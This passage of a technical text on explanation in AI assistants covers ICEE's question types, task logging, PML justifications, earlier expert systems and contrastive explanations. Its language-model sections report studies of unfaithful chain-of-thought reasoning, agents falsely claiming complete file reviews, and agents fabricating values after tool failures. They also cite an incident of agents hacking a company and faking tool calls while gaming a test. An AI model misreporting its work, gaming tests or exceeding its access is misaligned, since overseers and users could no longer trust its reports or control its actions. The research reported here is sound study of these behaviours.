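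The seven request types cover the four common questions fairly well, but users asked "Why *did* you do that?", whereas ICEE's example of a motivation request is about a task that CALO is still doing. The formal justification behind it also explained why a task was currently running. A user who finds that an order has already gone out needs the reasons that applied at the time. ICEE kept information about completed tasks, so it had some of the material for an answer, but a list of past steps doesn't by itself give the reasons for them.

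Failures are a more serious gap, since a single wrong answer could make a user stop trusting CALO. McGuinness and colleagues list no separate request type for "What went wrong?", the obvious question after a wrong answer. In their symposium paper, they describe explaining failures and conflicts as current and future work. ICEE's first strategies therefore handled slow or puzzling behavior better than wrong answers.

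### Other ways to collect questions

A team that can't interview experienced users can record the questions people ask while watching the assistant. In 2006, Taylor, Knudsen and Holt described an explanation system for simulated fighter pilots in *Explaining Agent Behavior*. They started with questions users had asked in an earlier study of the pilots' display and added general categories from research on how people ask questions, such as what caused an event ("Why did you fire your missile?") and why an expected event didn't happen ("Why didn't you fire your missile?"). Haynes and colleagues analyzed the questions from the earlier study in more depth, and by 2009 they had identified ten types of question a user might have about an intelligent system.

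A checklist of general question categories helps a team find gaps. Fourteen CALO users might by chance never ask why something didn't happen, even though people ask such questions in most settings. A checklist also tends to produce too many questions, and the pilots' display dealt with this by offering only those relevant to the current situation. Users could click on an aircraft to ask about its altitude or the goals that involved it. They couldn't ask about the past directly, but they could replay the recording and stop at the moment that interested them.

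Designers can also derive the questions from the system itself. In *Model-Based Contrastive Explanations for Explainable Planning*, Krarup, Cashmore and colleagues worked through the ways a plan could have been different and kept the seven questions they thought most widely useful. These include why the plan uses one action instead of another and why one action doesn't come before a second. All seven are contrastive, meaning the user compares what happened with something they expected. The method guarantees that the planner can handle every question, but not that users will ask them.

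*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a later study, provides some reassurance on that point. It classifies 168 questions that people asked about plans in three domains. In 89.9% of them, the person asked about a specific decision and compared it with an alternative. Only five were "how" questions and six were "what" questions.

Judging by the four common ones, CALO's users rarely put their questions that way, most likely because they were in a different situation. Someone studying a finished plan can see every step and has nothing to wait for, so they won't ask what is happening or when it will be finished. "Why did you do that?" may also contain an unspoken comparison. A user who asks why CALO booked Wednesday probably expected Tuesday, and an answer that doesn't mention Tuesday won't explain what they wanted to know. ICEE could include the conditions that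 made CALO prefer one task to another, but its request types gave users no obvious place to name the alternative they had in mind.

Focus groups are quicker than interviews after two weeks of use, but the prompt can easily determine the result. Goel, Sikka and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model*, held five of them for AskJill, which answers questions about Skillsync, a system that matches companies' training needs with college courses. Fifteen prospective users watched a demonstration. At several pages, the facilitator paused and asked what they would want to ask AskJill about using the interface. The researchers collected 52 questions this way:

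| Subject of the question | Number |
| --- | --- |
| A task in Skillsync | 16 |
| Knowledge that Skillsync infers | 10 |
| The process it follows | 10 |
| The context of the current interaction | 8 |
| Raw data and information | 6 |
| Vocabulary | 2 |

Many of the task questions were requests for instructions, such as how to add a competency. This is to be expected when a facilitator asks people about an interface they have only just seen. Two weeks later, the same people might have known how to do this and wanted to know why Skillsync kept recommending the wrong course.

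At the time, AskJill answered only questions about tasks and vocabulary, which made up 18 of the 52 questions (about 35%) by the researchers' count. Collecting questions well doesn't help much if the team then supports the easiest ones to answer.

### Does a language-model agent need a list?

Fouilhé and colleagues let users type any question into a chat window, but they kept a fixed set of question types behind it. A language model assigns each question to one of these types and to a goal, so that "Do I have the time to buy shoes?" becomes a question about whether the shopping goal is possible. Other software computes the answer, and a language model puts it into words. If no type matches, the translation step is supposed to return an empty result. The list of types therefore determines what users can find out, even though they don't see it.

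Even if a developer leaves out the list of questions and lets an agent answer from whatever is in its context, someone must still decide which facts the agent records. An agent that keeps no log of the pages it opened can't reliably answer "What sources did you use?", even if its reply sounds fluent.

The studies of OpenClaw suggest some questions to add to CALO's list. Their researchers collected ratings, comments and complaints, so turning these into questions takes some guesswork. The students who were surprised to find a new file might have asked "Which files did you create or change?" Those who objected to the unapproved email needed to ask "What exactly are you about to send, and to whom?" before it went out. Reddit users who worried about bills and usage limits might have asked "What has this cost so far?" ICEE's history and plan requests could cover the questions about files and email,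 but none of its request types was about cost.

### Signs of a wrong list

A lack of requests is the hardest sign to interpret. Users who don't ask for explanations may be satisfied, may not know that they can ask, or may have tried once and received a useless answer. In the pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, use was low because people had trouble forming questions. A team that looked only at the number of requests might have concluded that nobody wanted explanations.

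Rephrasing is easier to interpret. If a user asks "Why is this taking so long?", gets an answer about the purpose of GetApproval, and then asks "But what are you waiting for?", the assistant has probably misclassified the first question. Similarly, if users regularly read an explanation of the quotes and then phone the vendors to check anyway, the explanation may have answered the wrong question.

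Some questions won't match any type. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), which assesses systems partly by the forms of explanation they provide, gives the example "What situation would give an outcome of X?", which doesn't immediately fit any of its question types. A CALO user might similarly ask what would have to change for the order to go out today. Moore and Paris (1991) argued in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* that designers can't foresee every type of question, so they should make it possible to add more later.

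To decide which questions to add, the team has to keep the ones the assistant failed to answer. After each reply, AskJill shows the prompt "Was this answer helpful" and stores the response for retraining. When it can't answer, it can steer the user toward topics it covers. This is often useful, but if the user accepts the new topic, the exchange will look like a success in the log unless the software also saves the original question.

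Suggested questions create a similar problem. If users choose most of their questions from a menu, the log will largely reflect what the menu offered, and a poor list can look popular. The team should count typed questions separately from clicked ones. It could also hide the suggestions in a small share of sessions to see which questions people ask unprompted.

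## Recording what the assistant did

If a user asks "What are you waiting for?" about the laptop order, ICEE can answer only if it can find out that GetQuotes is running, that the procedure calls for three quotes and that two have arrived. SPARK, which ran CALO's tasks, needed this information to run them. But a program can use information without making it available to other programs. A simple purchasing script might keep the number of quotes in a variable that no other software can read, and nobody could build an explainer for that script without changing it.

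SPARK made these facts available through the introspective predicates that Glass and McGuinness specified in 2006. McGuinness and colleagues sort these queries into three classes and argue that ICEE could explain any task system that supports all three.

### The three classes of query

Basic procedure information changes little between runs. A query about the laptop order might be "Which subtasks does the purchasing procedure contain?" This class also covers how a procedure originated, including whether CALO learned it.

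Execution information becomes available when a task starts. It includes, for example, which conditions for finishing GetQuotes are still unmet. It also includes the history of completed tasks, so ICEE can still look up GetQuotes after CALO has moved on to the approval.

Projection information covers steps that CALO hasn't taken. These include future steps, as in "What will CALO do after somebody signs the form?", and alternatives at decision points that CALO has already passed, as in "Which other vendors could CALO have asked?"

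Some of this information is much easier to supply than the rest. SPARK can look up a stored procedure at any time. It can also report that GetApproval comes next, but any finishing time is a guess until the vendors reply. Past alternatives are easily lost because CALO doesn't need the list of other vendors once it has picked three. Unless the developers make SPARK keep that list, ICEE can't explain why CALO left a particular vendor out.

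### Taking a snapshot

A program called the wrapper collected the information from SPARK. When a user asked about a task, ICEE told the wrapper which tasks to look at, and the wrapper worked backwards from what CALO was doing. For GetQuotes, the steps would be:

1. Ask SPARK for its current intentions, which include GetQuotes.
2. Ask which procedure instance led to GetQuotes. A procedure instance is one run of a procedure with the details filled in, such as buying this laptop for this user.
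3. Ask which preconditions CALO met before the procedure could run, and which termination conditions it has satisfied so far.
4. Repeat the queries for whatever those answers depend on, until the snapshot contains both the current state and the earlier decisions that led to it.

The wrapper then wrote the result to a database. The database's layout, called the action schema, had places for intentions, procedures, procedure instances, variables and conditions, and for the links between them. Here is an invented record for GetQuotes:

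| Entry | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Time of snapshot | Wednesday, 10:15 |
| Intention | GetQuotes |
| Procedure instance that established it | Laptop purchase no. 12 |
| Precondition met at the start | A laptop specification exists |
| Variable: quote 1 | Vendor A, $1,450 |
| Variable: quote 2 | Vendor B, $1,520 |
| Variable: quote 3 | Vendor C, no value yet |
| Termination condition | Three quotes from three sources: not satisfied |

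ICEE can infer from the empty variable and the unmet condition that CALO is waiting for vendor C, although no entry records this. It can't infer whether vendor C is slow or never received the request, because the record doesn't include when CALO sent the request or whether it arrived. If the email bounced, ICEE would correctly report that CALO is waiting for vendor C, and the user would keep waiting for a quote that won't come.

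### Deciding what to record

McGuinness and colleagues designed the wrapper and the schema to meet three criteria.

Salience means that the wrapper should collect information likely to answer a question a user might have. The missing delivery status in the GetQuotes record is a failure of salience, since "Did they get my request?" is an obvious question.

Reusability means that the same information should help with other tasks that involve reasoning about actions, such as working out what state the assistant is in or learning new procedures. The effort of recording then benefits several components. Reuse may also keep the record accurate, because developers are more likely to notice errors in it if those errors break their own component.

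Generality means that the schema should fit other kinds of agent. McGuinness and colleagues had in mind production systems, which run on if-then rules, and blackboard systems, in which separate components cooperate through a shared workspace. A procedure in SPARK corresponds to a "knowledge source" in a blackboard system, and both fit the same place in the schema.

These criteria can conflict. A component that learns procedures may need a record of every failed attempt, which most users would never ask about. A schema general enough for many agents may also be unable to record details specific to one of them.

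With a general design, a team using a different agent has less to build. According to the updated paper by McGuinness and colleagues, the team needs only a new wrapper and can keep the schema, justification format and explanation strategies. That probably understates the work, because a wrapper can only retrieve information that the agent makes available. ICEE's wrapper used an expanded set of SPARK's introspective predicates, so somebody had to extend SPARK even though it already supported introspection. In 2007, the group was designing an explainer for a second learning system, GILA, on the same plan and reported encouraging early signs. It had only one working wrapper at that point, so the case for reuse rested mostly on the design.

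### When the record is wrong

The user never sees the database, so faults in it show up as strange answers. Here is how some of them would look in the laptop order:

| Fault in the record | What the user notices |
| --- | --- |
| SPARK never logged a decision | ICEE says that CALO asked vendor C but can't say why |
| The snapshot is out of date | ICEE says that a quote is missing when the user can see it on the screen |
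| The wrapper collected too much | The answer is correct but so long that the user stops reading |
| The record shows an attempt as a success | ICEE says that CALO asked three vendors, although one email bounced |
| Something happened outside CALO | ICEE says that the form needs a signature after a manager has signed a paper copy |

ICEE could build a new justification for each request or reuse an existing one. Reusing one is quicker, but the answer may be outdated. Showing when the reused justification was built would help, since users can forgive an outdated answer marked "as of 10:15" more easily than a false statement with no time attached.

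Recording too much detail is the easiest fault to repair, because ICEE can leave the excess out of its answers. A decision the assistant didn't record may be impossible to recover once the task is over. Builders should therefore record more than any user will want to read, but within limits, because a full record of someone's purchases and meetings is a privacy risk.

### Why a language model's reasons are different

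SPARK started GetApproval because the third quote had arrived and met the condition. ICEE's record included that condition, so ICEE could explain the action by its actual cause instead of having CALO generate a plausible explanation.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of records kept by language-model agents, explains why this is unusual. Establishing that one step depended on another normally requires removing or changing the first and seeing whether the second still happens. But when the surrounding software itself starts a step in response to an event, it can log the cause directly. SPARK's conditions seem to fit this exception.

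A language model has no stored list of intentions for a wrapper to query. It picks its next action by generating text, through a computation spread over a huge number of parameters. It can write out reasoning before its answer, called a chain of thought, or give reasons afterwards if asked. In both cases, the model generates these reasons as more text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training scores the answer, and that a model can reach the right answer without following the reasoning it wrote down. This objective doesn't require the written reasoning to be accurate.

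Researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can test a stated reason if they already know what influenced the answer. They usually plant the influence themselves. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and used a second model to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

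The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 influenced answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters explained little of the difference. The type of hint made a large one:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
| --- | --- |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
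| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The first two rows are worrying for an office assistant, because earlier decisions and the opinions of senior people might sway a purchase.

The percentages depend heavily on the measurement method. The overall rate was 82.6% with a different classifier, which looked for keywords first. Young measured 74.8% for the model DeepSeek-R1, whereas Chen and colleagues reported 39% in 2025. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment explain the gap. A model would also count as influenced if it switched to the hinted option for an unrelated reason.

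Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, using a rougher keyword count. Mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone reading only the final answers would have learned much less about what influenced these models than someone reading the chains of thought.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating reasoning as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint. A written explanation has to compress a complicated computation, so the model may leave out the hint for brevity and still report other steps that mattered. They first reproduced the high rate of omission in three fairly small models, where at least 80% of the answers influenced by a hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. They then replaced that reasoning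 with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it left out the hint.

They also sampled many responses to each question, reasoning that a model that omits the hint for brevity should still mention it in some of them. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside an answer.

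Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omitted hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, but a user who asks why the assistant chose vendor B still needs the real reason. If that reason was a remark about the boss's favorite brand, an answer that discusses only battery life leaves it out. The user also sees only one answer, rather than 16.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found a similar problem without artificial, planted hints. Fifteen frontier models answered pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the two things compared, so giving the same answer to both was a contradiction. The models sometimes answered "no" to both and changed their arguments to fit. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports the reverse, that models other than GPT-4o gave opposite answers to the same question with nearly the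 same step-by-step reasoning.

### Whether agents do what they write

Agents also act, so researchers can compare the written decision with the action. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) made this comparison in simulated poker, where simple arithmetic gives a reference move for every decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision only 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so 1.4% of the time.

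Those figures come from agents that put their decision on a separate, labeled line. When Wang's software tried to extract the decision from ordinary sentences, the apparent mismatch for Haiku rose to 26.4%, mostly because the software picked up moves the model had mentioned but rejected. A builder who wants to check an agent's decisions automatically should therefore ask for them in a fixed format.

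The weak point was the step from reasoning to decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7% to justify staying in. It restated a rule that said to raise, then decided to call because the hand looked marginal. Misapplying a rule in this way accounted for a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, and 99.5% of these mistakes were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

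An agent that writes "I will order from vendor B" will probably do so, but the calculation above that line may not be why it chose that vendor.

Written reasoning can still be useful. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that it may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and suggests thinking of it as a scratchpad that helps the model with long tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that models can keep writing long after they have settled on one. If these findings carry over to office work, a written comparison of 20 delivery costs deserves more trust than a sentence about why one brand "feels" more reliable.

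### What a log of tool calls can supply

A language-model agent acts through tools, such as a browser, an email program or a command line. Other software runs these tools, so it can record each call and its result without querying the model. This gives a builder a record of past actions similar to ICEE's.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) show how much difference such a log makes. They asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the tool calls. The test was lenient, since a file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened or unseen in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the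 gap.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had seen every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, and simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so these rates don't apply to all agent work. The files fit in every model's context window (the text a model can take in at once), so lack of room doesn't explain why agents left some unread.

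Users run into the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies users' reports of failures, found 679 (10.3%) in which an agent had misstated its own actions. In one, the agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it could see a reservation page it had not captured, then acted as if the booking existed. The log contained no result that supported the claim, so anyone with the log could have spotted the mistake.

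The quality of a log depends on the results that the tools return. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool fails. In 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, they asserted a value they didn't have or invented a reason for withholding it. Nearly all of the variation depended on whether the tool's response clearly indicated the failure, and agents that received a clear error reported it honestly. So if vendor C's page fails to load, the browser tool should return an explicit error instead of an empty page, which improves both the log and what the agent tells the user.

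### What the log leaves out

A log of tool calls can be used to answer many of the questions that ICEE classed as execution history, and some about status, time and sources. It is much less useful for questions about motivation. Suppose an agent opens vendor A's page, then vendor B's, and orders from B. The agent may have chosen B because of the price on B's page, the user's remark about the boss, or something the model learned in training. The order of events in the log fits all three explanations. The log also doesn't show vendors that the model considered without looking them up, or future steps that the model hasn't written down.

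The software can support the statement "the agent read this page" only in the sense that the page's text entered the model's context. It cannot establish that the text affected the agent's choice.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend tracking where each link in a record came from. The software may have recorded the link, a person or model may have inferred it later, or the agent may have declared it. An assistant could pass this on to its users so that they know which statements they can check: "Opened vendor B's page at 10:02 (recorded). Chose vendor B for its battery life (the agent's own account)."

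A team can find out what caused a choice by rerunning it with something changed. McGuinness and colleagues describe a module Johnson built in 1994, before ICEE, that reconstructed the situation in which an agent had made a decision, then altered it hypothetically to discover which elements were critical. For the laptop order, a team could repeat the choice ten times with the remark about the boss and ten times without it, using simulated tools so that no real orders are placed. If the agent picks vendor B nine times with the remark and twice without it, the remark probably mattered, even if the agent gave a different reason.

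Reruns are too slow and expensive to use for every question. When a team can write a rule down in advance, it is simpler to enforce it with ordinary code than to leave the decision to the model. If the code blocks every order until a signed form arrives, the entry "blocked: no signature" gives the real cause of the delay, as SPARK's conditions did. But this doesn't help explain why the model preferred one acceptable laptop to another.

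The log also needs protection from later changes, including changes by the agent. Most of the recording systems surveyed by Wang and colleagues have no reported safeguard against this. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software that runs the tools should therefore write the log somewhere the agent can't reach.

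## Turning the record into an answer

The snapshot of GetQuotes contains an empty variable and an unmet condition, but a user who has waited two days for a laptop needs this explained in a sentence. ICEE worked in two stages, first building a justification for the task, then selecting the part relevant to the user's question and putting it into words.

### Three reasons for executing a task

McGuinness and colleagues gave every task justification the same kind of conclusion, that the agent is now executing some task T. They supported this conclusion with three claims, which one can write as:

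Executing(T, now) ⇐ Relevant(T, G) ∧ Applicable(T, t₀) ∧ Unfinished(T, now)

- T is the task, such as GetQuotes.
- G is a high-level goal of the agent that the user is aware of and agrees with.
- t₀ is the time when T started, and "now" is the time of the snapshot.
- Relevant(T, G) means that completing T will further G.
- Applicable(T, t₀) means that the conditions necessary to start T held at t₀.
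- Unfinished(T, now) means that at least one condition necessary to end T is still unmet.
- ∧ means "and", and ⇐ means "because".

If the user deletes the laptop specification on Tuesday, CALO still had what it needed to start GetQuotes on Monday. But ICEE has to check whether the task is unfinished each time it takes a snapshot, because the third quote may have arrived since the previous snapshot.

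The three claims explain why the task is running but don't prove that it is, so the arrow can't mean "it follows that". If CALO crashed after the second quote, GetQuotes would still serve the purchase, would still have started properly and would still be unfinished, but nothing would be running. ICEE gets the fact that the task is running from SPARK's list of current intentions, and a user who asks "why" already takes that fact for granted.

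Relevance also depends on the user. If the user asked for the laptop, "I am trying to buy a laptop" is a satisfying answer, and ICEE can stop there. If a colleague asked for it, the same answer prompts another question, and ICEE has to find a higher-level goal that this user accepts.

### How PML stores a justification

ICEE stored its justifications in the Proof Markup Language (PML), which members of the same group had designed so that programs on the web could exchange the reasons for their answers. Pinheiro da Silva, McGuinness and Fikes illustrate PML in *A Proof Markup Language for Semantic Web Services* with a program called the Wine Agent, which concludes that a dish called Tony's Specialty is seafood, partly from the premise that crab is a kind of seafood. Before ICEE, reasoning and text-extraction systems had used PML for their explanations, but no program that executed tasks had.

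The basic unit is a node set, which holds one conclusion. An inference step inside the node set records how a program reached that conclusion, including the rule it applied, the time, and the antecedents, which are other node sets whose conclusions serve as premises. Those node sets can have inference steps and antecedents of their own, so a justification branches until it reaches statements that came directly from a source. PML has a special rule for these statements, called direct assertion.

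Filled in for the laptop order, the justification for GetQuotes could look like this:

```
CALO is executing GetQuotes
├─ RELEVANCE: GetQuotes furthers a goal that the user accepts
│  ├─ The user asked CALO to buy a laptop
│  └─ GetQuotes is a subtask of buying a laptop
├─ APPLICABILITY: CALO had what it needed to start GetQuotes
│  ├─ GetQuotes needs a laptop specification
│  └─ A laptop specification existed at the start
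└─ TERMINATION: GetQuotes is still unfinished
   ├─ GetQuotes ends when CALO has three quotes from three sources
   └─ CALO does not have three quotes
      ├─ Vendor A quoted $1,450
      ├─ Vendor B quoted $1,520
      └─ The variable for vendor C's quote is empty
```

Each line is the conclusion of one node set, and the lines indented directly below it are its antecedents.

A node set can have several inference steps, each of which proves the same conclusion in a different way. To count the complete proofs of a conclusion N, multiply the number of proofs of the antecedents within each inference step, then add up the results:

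proofs(N) = Σ (over inference steps s of N) Π (over antecedents a of s) proofs(a)

A direct assertion counts as one proof. Suppose the user also needs laptop prices for next year's budget and can use the same quotes. The relevance claim then has two proofs, one through the purchase and one through the budget, while applicability and termination have one each. That makes 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 proofs that CALO is executing GetQuotes, so an explainer has to decide which goal to mention.

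A node set can also have no inference steps. Pinheiro da Silva and colleagues use such a node set for a goal that a program hasn't proved, which is different from a goal it has shown to be false. The difference matters for termination because, if nothing in the justification proves that three quotes exist, the third quote may be missing or the wrapper may have failed to query for it. ICEE can report that a quote is missing only if SPARK has recorded the condition as unsatisfied.

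Software can check whether a justification is well formed, for example whether each step has as many premises as its rule requires and each direct assertion has a source. These checks don't establish that the premises are true. If CALO has misread vendor A's price, a justification that uses the wrong price can still pass them.

One advantage of PML was that a single justification could cover both task execution and ordinary deduction. For instance, a reasoning component might conclude that a quote doesn't count because the quoted model has too little memory. That deduction could go under the termination branch, so the user would learn why CALO was still waiting even though three vendors had replied.

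### From a question to an answer

Suppose the user asks, "Why haven't you completed GetQuotes yet?" The question passes through ICEE as follows:

1. CALO's user interface sends a structured request to the explanation dispatcher, giving the type of question and the task.
2. The dispatcher uses the type to choose an explainer. This question is about a task, so it goes to the task manager explainer. ICEE's design had separate explainers for knowledge and for constraints.
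3. The task manager explainer has the wrapper collect the facts about GetQuotes from SPARK and store them in the database.
4. The justification generator builds the tree from the database.
5. An explanation strategy retrieves the part of the tree that bears on the question and words it for the user.
6. The dispatcher returns the answer to the interface, along with suggested follow-up questions.

For this question, the strategy should use the termination branch. A suitable answer would be, "I need quotes from three sources. I have them from vendors A and B, but not from vendor C." The user can then phone vendor C, or decide that two quotes are enough and change the procedure.

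The system handles "Why are you doing GetQuotes?" the same way, but a strategy that reveals the task hierarchy uses the relevance branch instead and produces the answer "I am trying to buy a laptop, and GetQuotes is one subgoal in the process." This answer would only irritate the user who has been waiting for two days.

ICEE could answer both questions from one justification. The suggested follow-up questions named the task in full, so the user didn't have to restate the context.

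McGuinness and colleagues describe the choice of strategy in two ways. In one passage, the strategies create alternative explanations and ICEE selects the one most relevant to the question. In another, the dispatcher chooses the strategy. A builder should choose between these designs deliberately. Generating several answers first takes more work, but it lets the program discard an empty one, such as a list of preconditions for a task that has none.

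### What earlier programs could already explain

McGuinness and colleagues present two parts of their method as new: the distinction between relevance and applicability, and the treatment of termination. They write that previous approaches generally lacked both, and that most dealt with explaining inference. The comparison with earlier programs supports the claim about termination better than the claim about relevance.

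The best-known earlier program was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. It used if-then rules to work backward from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and asked the doctor for facts it couldn't infer. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by the project's members, its explanations began with a debugging command, added by one developer, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realized that an English version would show doctors why MYCIN was asking a question. The command later became WHY, and a second command, HOW, let doctors explore the reasoning in the other direction.

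Scott, Clancey and colleagues give an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in the hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the information will help determine the organism's category, lists three facts it has already established about the organism, and shows what it could conclude from the missing fact. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up to the next goal, identifying the organism. If the doctor asks HOW it established one of the facts, the result of a stain test, MYCIN replies that the doctor supplied it in answer to question 11.

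The first part of MYCIN's reply is about relevance, and MYCIN presented it separately from the established facts. This is only a partial precedent for ICEE, because those facts were premises for a medical conclusion rather than conditions for starting a task.

NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN, is a closer one. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes how it represented diagnosis as 30 tasks linked by 74 "metarules". Each metarule had a condition that determined when it applied and an action that could start another task. In one consultation, NEOMYCIN asks whether a patient called Mary has a fever. When the doctor types WHY, it replies that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. The reply first names the task that the question serves, then gives the condition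 that allowed the metarule to apply.

This is essentially the distinction between relevance and applicability, made 24 years before the ICEE paper, which doesn't cite NEOMYCIN. The ICEE researchers weren't the first to separate the two kinds of reason in an answer, but they usefully gave each its own place in a formal justification that other programs could read.

The claim about termination is stronger. NEOMYCIN's reply to HOW listed what it had done, what it was doing and what it would do next, so a doctor could see that it hadn't finished, but it didn't name an unmet condition that kept the task open. MYCIN's reply to WHY included a missing fact, but one the doctor was about to supply by answering the question on the screen. Both programs ran while the doctor sat at the keyboard, so they had little need to explain a two-day delay. CALO had to wait for vendors and managers, who might not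 reply until the next day, or at all.

McGuinness and colleagues mention a module that Schulman and Hayes-Roth built in 1988 for BB1, a blackboard system. The module explained an action by relating it to the system's control plan, a stored overall strategy for deciding what to work on. But McGuinness and colleagues point out that CALO and most other intelligent systems had no control plan. ICEE therefore built its explanations from CALO's goals, procedures and conditions.

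### How much to say, and when

ICEE chose from a limited set of strategies. Its user model contained only preferences, so it had no estimate of what the user knew about purchasing. Past interactions were a weak guide, because a user who had asked many questions about GetQuotes might be confused by the procedure or just in a hurry for the laptop.

A richer user model would have been difficult to build. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, doubts that programs can learn enough from ordinary use to place people in anything but a few crude categories. NEOMYCIN instead asked users at the start of a consultation whether they were experts in medicine or in the system, and adjusted its vocabulary to match. For a medical expert, it replaced "triggers" with "is strongly associated with". An office assistant could similarly ask new users whether they had ordered equipment before, and an honest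 answer would probably be more useful than weeks of inference from clicks.

An explanation can also give too much detail. Gilbert reports that early explanations based on proof traces were wordy, followed the structure of the program's knowledge, and gave minute detail to users who wanted an overview. A user who asked a simple question and got all 13 lines of the GetQuotes tree would have the same complaint.

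Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested a way to shorten explanations by answering the question "Why did you do X instead of F?" In one example, an agent wants coffee. It can get it from the kitchen with a staff card, from the office of a colleague called Ann, or from a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card. A full explanation of that step contains six items:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
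- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann wasn't in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two items remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. Winikoff also compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated task trees. Beyond about ten items, the full explanations could keep growing while the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same size.

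People also responded better to shorter explanations in some respects. Winikoff analyzed 104 people's reactions to a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, after excluding 57 of 161 responses for failed attention checks or inconsistent answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust in the robot was 3.5 among people who read the shorter, contrastive explanations and 3.0 among those who read full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

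Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce confidence. They also give readers more statements to disagree with, which is good if the system is wrong. So a builder can't assume that adding true statements will make an answer more convincing.

Participants didn't always prefer the shorter version. In one scenario, the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with flipping it by throwing. It left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, since that applied to both methods, and participants preferred the full explanation. Winikoff thinks this may be because many of them never expected the robot to throw the pancake. The same could happen if CALO explained why it chose vendor B over vendor C to a user who was wondering why it was buying a laptop at all. The safest solution is to let the user name the alternative.

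Builders also have to decide when the assistant should explain something without being asked. In the exchanges that McGuinness and colleagues describe, the user asks first. MYCIN sometimes printed intermediate conclusions unprompted, such as the type of infection. According to Gilbert, people generally want an explanation when something surprises them and they can't account for it themselves. A program with a model of what its user could work out could therefore explain the rest without a request, but such a model is hard to build.

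Termination conditions offer an easier cue, because the assistant can compare how long a task has taken with how long similar tasks took. If GetQuotes usually takes a day, CALO could report on the second day that vendor C's quote is missing. About half of all tasks take longer than the median, so a message sent at the median time would interrupt the user on about every second task. Waiting until a task is slower than 95% of earlier ones would reduce this to one task in 20, but the message might come too late for somebody who needs the laptop by Friday.

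### Why this option and not another

ICEE's three supports work best for explaining a task that is the only sensible next step. They are much less useful for explaining why CALO chose one task over another. Suppose CALO asked vendor C when it could have asked vendor D. Asking either one would serve the purchase, and CALO could have started with either. A user who asks why CALO left out vendor D needs to know why it preferred C or what ruled D out.

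Applicability had some room for such preferences, but McGuinness and colleagues treat them as optional and give them no branch of their own. Winikoff's method handles them separately. It also has a gap where ICEE is strong, because it explains actions that the agent has already carried out:

| What the user wants to know | ICEE | Winikoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which goal does this serve? | Relevance | Desire |
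| What made it possible? | Applicability | Belief |
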